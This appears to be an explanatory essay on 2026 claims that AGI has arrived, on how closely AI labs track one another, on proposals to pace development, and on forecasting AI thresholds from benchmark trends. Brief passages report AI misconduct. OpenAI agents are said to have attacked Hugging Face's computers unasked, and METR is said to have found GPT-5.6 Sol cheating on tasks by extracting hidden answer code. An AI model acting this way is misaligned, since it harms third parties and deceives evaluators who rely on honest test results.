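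Financial markets might react sooner than growth statistics, because investors look ahead. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that some economists argue that if explosive growth were coming, it should already show in real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. In the simplest model of this effect, expecting growth of 30% instead of 2% would raise the real interest rate by 28 percentage points. According to Roytburg's headline, the market "doesn't care" about the claim that AGI has arrived. But interest rates can only reflect what investors believe, so this is evidence that they don't expect such growth, not that they are right.

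### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting that people will look back in a couple of years and date AGI to "about this time". Fischhoff's experiment gives us reason to be wary of dating AGI in hindsight. If people come to believe that AGI exists, they will probably think the signs in 2026 were clearer than they were.

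The most discussed evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score |
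|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its own hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement and described the test as saturated. Many reports compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own coverage and explains that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large jump in a short time.

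The higher score, obtained with the adapter, may better reflect what Astra can do in ordinary use, because people playing the games don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI had complained about the difference before Astra came out. In July it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

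ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, which surprised ARC Prize because it had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

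The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, made a similar objection the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he wrote that nobody knew how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. He said his judgement was very tentative because OpenAI had said little about how the system works.

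Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that Astra was trained on, declared that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same criticism of both Huang and Brockman. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* points out that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. It contrasts such claims with the Wrights' first flight, which outsiders could verify, but almost no outsiders did so for years.

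### What keeps the dispute open

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived mainly because they define it differently. Brockman and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same test results, which ARC Prize had produced. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes AI that does well-defined tasks under supervision, AI that people can leave to work alone, and AI that surpasses everyone. People who say that AGI is here usually mean the first kind, while people who deny it mean one of the other two.

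The other causes also contribute. Marcus's question about robustness is factual, and wider testing could answer it. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, slow adoption could hide a capability that already exists, just as old factory buildings made it hard to see what electric motors could do. But people could agree on how reliable Astra was and how much work it could do, and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

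*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, argues that if anyone had really crossed the AGI threshold, the dispute would have ended. *Scientific American* reasoned in much the same way about the Wrights in 1906 and was wrong. Continuing disagreement shows that a crossing has not been recognised, but it is weak evidence about whether one has happened.

Newer models have not ended the argument. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later in the autumn. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged that the model was "almost" there. In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, so he evidently thought it had not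 yet arrived. Legg had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s. Huxiu recounts that he and his colleagues learned a few years later that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had already used it in 1997, so the term itself was coined independently twice.

A definition fixed beforehand would settle only whether that definition had been met, and people who never accepted it wouldn't be bound by the result. At the end of 2024, for example, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with judges to decide. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the tasks. A few days later he credited Astra with one or two items on a ten-point list, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT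 6* (2026).

Some already reject Marcus's ten-task test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped write a different definition, and says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, since the tasks include Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any human can make. But Marcus agreed to the list well before Astra existed, which weakens the accusation that he moved the goalposts.

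ARC-AGI-3 shows how much else has to be fixed in advance. The games, scoring and human baseline were all in place before Astra, yet the result still varied by 37 points depending on the harness. A usable definition would have to specify the tasks, the required success rate, the tools and memory allowed, and who judges. People could then agree on when a system met it, as they did with Deep Blue's match, while still arguing over whether the system was AGI.

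Even companies with a lot of money at stake have found it difficult to recognise when a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made some of the companies' rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, they have since replaced that condition with a fixed term.

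## How closely AI laboratories follow one another

Several companies are trying to build AGI, and the leading ones often reach similar results within months of each other. If another company would soon have made the same advance, then the date of a threshold in AI depends little on any single company and may depend much more on what they all share.

### Multiples in AI

Backpropagation is how nearly all neural networks learn. A program works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error in the output, then adjusts every connection slightly. Henry Kelley published the core of the calculation in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, both for problems in control engineering such as choosing a flight path. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, gave a general version for computer programs in his 1970 master's thesis, which does not mention neural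 networks. Paul Werbos described the method again in his 1974 doctoral thesis and applied it to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published his own version in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it.

As with the transistor, the dates depend on the definition. The calculation appeared repeatedly over 26 years, but the people who applied it to neural networks all published within about four years of each other. Faster computers plausibly explain that later cluster, since the method is of little use on networks too small to do anything interesting.

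The variational autoencoder is a much closer case. This neural network learns to compress data, such as images, into a few numbers and rebuild the data from them, so it can also turn randomly chosen numbers into new images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London posted theirs 27 days later. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random choice, so both teams drew the random numbers separately and fed them in as an input. Kingma and Welling later added a note to their paper saying the other team had worked independently.

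Reasoning models are harder to classify. They write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese companies released comparable models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable reasoning model that anyone could download. By the same comparison, a downloadable model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

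DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked independently of each other, but not of OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps and did not explain its training in detail, but it had announced that reinforcement learning worked and that results kept improving when the model had longer to think. A rival that knows this can stop working on other approaches.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Forecasters had thought this unlikely. Both models solved the same five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers, while the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's.

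We can learn very little about timing from the two-day gap, because the Olympiad is held once a year. A company whose model became good enough in September 2024 would have announced its result in the same week as one whose model did so in June 2025. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in July 2024, one short of a gold medal, so at least one company had been close for a year.

In 2026 the companies began to make similar claims about AI improving AI, which is much harder to check. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, but that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, had not yet arrived. By September its chief executive was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it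 was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, this is another multiple discovery. But each company measures its own progress by its own definition, and none wants to appear behind, so simultaneous claims are weaker evidence than simultaneous exam results.

### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

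Seven weeks is the time it takes one model to overtake another, even if the same company made both. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI made every model that led between August 2025 and June 2026 except Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was ahead for 23 days. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, though its page is undated.

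Many leads are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the top score rose at about 16 points a year, or about two points every seven weeks. Epoch's 95% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, runs from 158 to 170. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, and ProPakistani reported that it had taken the lead by 161 to 160. After Epoch recalculated the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0.

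We can also look at how quickly other laboratories catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones.

| Published | What Epoch compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
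| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The last two rows cover narrower skills, so these figures don't show that open models were steadily falling behind. The estimate of the general lag is uncertain too. Epoch AI puts the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months or eight points, but at 16 points a year the frontier takes six months to rise eight points. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, scored 152.7, a level the best closed models had passed seven months earlier. Because the scores are so uncertain, the estimated lag depends a lot on which closed model we treat as equivalent.

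Chinese models, most of which are open, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### Why five laboratories are fewer than five trials

AI laboratories share so much that one laboratory's failure to solve a problem is evidence about the others' chances, which would not be true if they worked in complete isolation.

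AI laboratories use the same published methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and every leading company adopted it. The laboratories also hire one another's staff. At least seven of the first 20 signatories listed on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, used to work at OpenAI and now work for a competitor. The laboratories also depend on the same factories, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they train on.

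Some laboratories may also learn directly from a rival's model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later replied that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning, but that its training data came from the web and so would have included some text written by other companies' models. If a company can only distil what a rival has already built, it hasn't solved the original problem independently.

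Laboratories that use the same methods can also have the same failures. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if this one had happened to it.

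To see how much a common approach matters, suppose each of five laboratories has a 41% chance of reaching some threshold within five years, which is what a hazard rate of 10% a year implies. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. Now suppose instead that all five rely on one approach, which has a 50% chance of being able to reach the threshold at all. If it can, each laboratory has an 82% chance of succeeding within the five years, and if it can't, they all fail. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 0.5 × 82%, or 41%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

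0.5 × (1 − 0.18⁵) ≈ 50%

The five laboratories' 50% chance of success is only nine percentage points better than a single laboratory's. About 1.3 independent laboratories would have the same chance, so in this example the other four add very little. The 50% chance that the approach works is invented, and real laboratories do try different things, so five real laboratories are probably equivalent to somewhere between 1.3 and five independent ones.

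The example also explains why successes come close together. If the five are independent, the average gap between the first success and the second is two and a half years. If they share an approach that works, the gap is about nine months. When several laboratories succeed at nearly the same time, we should therefore suspect a common cause. Their success isn't strong evidence that they will also reach the next threshold quickly, because the approach they share may not work for it.

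A short gap may also reflect how quickly laboratories learn from one another. Suppose we treated the 130 days between o1-preview and the two Chinese models as the gap between independent successes by five equal teams. The average wait for the first success would then be four fifths of the gap, or 104 days, and we would conclude that reasoning models became possible around the end of May 2024. But OpenAI had reportedly been working on the method since at least November 2023, without knowing that it could work. DeepSeek and Moonshot spent the 130 days knowing that OpenAI had succeeded, and repeating a known success can take much less time than achieving it first.

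### When one laboratory slows and when all of them do

If five independent laboratories each have a hazard rate of 10% a year, the mean wait for the first success is two years. The table shows how that wait changes if some or all of them slow down now.

| Change | Mean wait for the first success |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| One laboratory stops for six weeks | 2 years and 8 days |
| One laboratory stops for good | 2.5 years |
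| All five stop for a year, then resume | 3 years |
| A chip shortage halves every laboratory's rate | 4 years |
| A law cuts every laboratory's rate to 2% a year | 10 years |

A forecaster should therefore focus less on any one company's decisions than on the chip supply, laws and agreements that affect all companies. A war over Taiwan, for example, could slow every company that depends on TSMC.

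The size of the difference depends on how many laboratories have a real chance. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will find it hard to catch up. If only two laboratories had a chance and the mean wait were still two years, losing one would double the mean wait to four years.

The calculation also leaves out how the other laboratories would respond. If followers learn from the leader, they will slow down when it stops, so the delay will be longer than the table shows. If the leader's customers, staff and investors move to its rivals, the delay will be shorter. A joint pause may also delay success by less than the length of the pause if chips and published methods keep improving during it.

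We can also use the lags to estimate how much stopping a company would delay the frontier. Suppose the companies all follow the same path of progress, a fixed time apart, and the others would continue along it if the leader stopped. Stopping the leader would then delay the frontier only by the second company's lag, which in 2026 was often only weeks. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would take the lead after about seven months.

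That assumes Chinese companies could keep advancing at the same speed with nobody to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they would push the frontier very far. Epoch's record can't settle this, because American companies have made every leading model since 2023, so Chinese companies have had somebody to follow throughout that time.

### The proposals to pace development

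Several proposals in 2026 aimed to make all the leading laboratories slow down together. In June, Anthropic suggested what it called a global coordination mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company said this would require all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to check on them.

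In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they didn't call for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The table shows why that pressure is hard to resist, since a company that stops alone gives up its chance of being first and delays everybody else's success by only a few months.

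Amodei published his essay in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

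In the five-laboratory example, no single company could gain that much time, because even a permanent stop by one adds only six months. All five would have to cut their rates by a third to gain one year, and by half to gain two. In the other estimate, even a halt by every American company might gain less than a year unless China joined in or its laboratories slowed down once they had nobody to follow.

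Amodei also wants Chinese laboratories to catch up more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These policies would limit some of the ways one laboratory can follow another, but they could also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that his third step requires.

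The heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed the essay. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let in outside evaluators too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, a forecaster who relied on public models would see a slowdown that was not happening inside the laboratories.

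The two governments whose cooperation matters most were hostile to a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both objections are based on the assumption that whoever is first gets the gains, which is also why neither country wants to stop alone.

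Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. By November, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, were advising companies on how to reduce this legal risk.

Other critics accept that AI needs restraint but don't trust the industry to provide it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. A company in first place would benefit from an agreement that kept its competitors from catching up. Amodei's motives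 don't affect whether a joint slowdown would work, but they are a good reason to have somebody else set its terms.

At the end of November Anthropic, acting alone, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one. In the five-laboratory example, a six-week stop by one company delays the first success by about eight days. Amodei mainly hoped that others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, though he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

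The same essay set out principles for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Since the median lead lasts about seven weeks, a company could wait 14 days alone with little risk, but if it waited 60 to 90 days alone, it would risk losing its place. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind because of the rule. The delay would recur with each generation of models. If a generation took six months and work on the next one stopped completely during the wait, each generation would take a third to a half longer. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people could keep working with older models.

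Such a law would work only if somebody could check that companies were obeying it. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting in outside evaluators, but reports that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone could write rules for risk assessments that would be hard for a determined company to get around.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. Some politicians consider his position too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An American ban would bind every company that has led Epoch's index since 2023,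 but not the Chinese companies about seven months behind.

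## Dating transformative AI

Anyone who wants to stop AI before it crosses a threshold has to say which threshold they mean and how close it is. Forecasters mostly argue about four. The first is an automated coder, which could replace the programmers at an AI company. The second is automated AI research, which could replace its scientists as well. The third is self-sustaining improvement, in which AI's own contribution to AI research keeps progress accelerating even if human effort doesn't grow. The fourth is a large and lasting rise in economic growth, and only this one would by itself make AI transformative in the way farming and the industrial revolution were.

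Extending a trend predicted the date of the computer chess threshold fairly well because the quantity was measured, the level to reach was known, and the process behind the trend kept working the same way. The AI thresholds meet these conditions less well.

| Threshold | Measured quantity | Critical level | Stable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Time horizons on tidy software tasks | Disputed, and there may be none | Progress has been faster since 2024 |
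| Automated AI research | Success rates on real research tasks | Clear in words, but nobody knows the matching score | AI already speeds up its own development |
| Self-sustaining improvement | Indirect estimates only | Exactly 1, in the standard model | Returns to research may fall |
| Economy-wide growth | National output | No agreed figure | No rising trend to extend |

### What a time horizon measures

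The most widely used measure of AI's progress at programming comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

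probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b). If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, b is 1, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

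A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success is about even across such tasks, but it varies widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

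METR times people who are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would usually be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Models do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result.

### Dates for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used this measure to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

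A forecaster extends the trend by counting the doublings between today's horizon and the target, then multiplying by the doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away.

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives two estimates of the current doubling time that fall between these, 4 months from Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Lifland.

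| Doubling time | Horizon of a work-month | Horizon of a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of threshold affects the projected date about as much as the choice of trend. Moving from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the date by 13 months for a work-month threshold and by 26 months for a work-year threshold. Choosing a work-year instead of a work-month delays it by 10 to 23 months, depending on the trend.

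Nobody knows which column, if either, would indicate an automated coder. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months. By August he and his colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

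They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from it, so that no help counts as zero, and extend the result at its recent doubling rate. This is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends on programmers' own estimates. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

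### Jumps that come from the metric

Some of the apparent progress comes from changes in how METR measures it. In January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Growth between the two models was therefore 16-fold on the old collection and 59-fold on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though a slightly different selection of models contributed to this. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but people had completed only five of the 31 longest in timed trials, and METR used estimated times for the rest.

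A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be easier at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed most of this easy range between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which could have made the trend since 2024 look too steep. But the horizon still doubled about every 97 days as it rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, so the easy range doesn't explain most of the speed.

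The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person's speed and another's would change them by a factor of 2.3, shifting every date in the table by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months on the middle trend. METR may also have used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

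An analyst's choices can also change the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to one or two months of progress. One of the original study's main authors had already complained, in a January note for METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The larger difficulty is that the tasks are now too easy to measure current models. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current version of the tasks, and even the work-month is ten times that long. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

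| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. The last would mean Sol had already passed the work-month threshold. These two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, more than a year of progress even on the fastest trend. METR considers none of the three figures robust, though it judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

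### Automated AI research

An AI researcher also has to decide which ideas are worth testing, and that is harder to measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather rely entirely on them than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An answer of 100% would come close to meeting the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, at least for that team. But this is a single survey about a hypothetical trade, so it gives no trend to extrapolate, and OpenAI did not ask about giving up human researchers permanently.

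OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do on real research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These four figures are enough to fit METR's curve roughly, if typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon on real work then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At that rate it would reach a work-month around May 2029 and a work-year in late 2030, both at least two years later than the dates in the middle row of the table. These dates are much less certain than those based on METR's series because they use data from only two months.

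On the same fitted curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but hardly more reliable on short ones. A company that needs dependable work would therefore see much less progress than one that can run an agent several times and discard the failures.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the real and benchmark horizons both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam finds that the real horizon is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

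This is good evidence that extending METR's trend line gives dates that are too early for ordinary work inside an AI company. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress because, as OpenAI warns, employees may give agents different tasks as models improve. If researchers now give agents harder two-hour tasks than before, the success rate will understate the improvement.

Success rates also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running models efficiently. The researchers credited people with most of the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

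Models also do worst at judgement in independent tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checking makes it much easier to train a model on programming than on choosing a research direction. Epoch AI, whose capabilities index has the same limitation, warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

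Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research led by Claude under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's measurements of automation to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude already leads, but companies probably automate the easiest work first.

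### Self-sustaining improvement

If AI could do all the research, better AI would mean more research, which would produce still better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further discoveries become harder.

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let Q be all the research input so far. Suppose that each doubling of Q produces r doublings of S. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the speed at which research gets done. To double S again, however, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

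2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The critical value is r = 1. Above it, each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of efficiency, and progress accelerates. Below it, progress continues but keeps slowing down. The table starts with a doubling that takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | First five together take |
|---|---|---|---|
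| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 months | 17 months |

When r is above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, just as von Foerster's formula gave an infinite population. It must therefore fail before that date, but it can still describe several doublings.

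Like the Chicago pile, the model has a known critical value, but AI researchers have nothing as good as the indium foil for measuring how close they are to it. One way to estimate r is to compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in total research input. If efficiency tripled while research input doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. Both quantities are hard to measure, and r will fall if the best ideas run out.

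AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, so doubling their number may not double research output. If it multiplies output by only 2^α, progress accelerates only when r is above 1/α. With α at 0.5, r would have to exceed 2, so two forecasters who agree on r but not on α could disagree about whether improvement will sustain itself.

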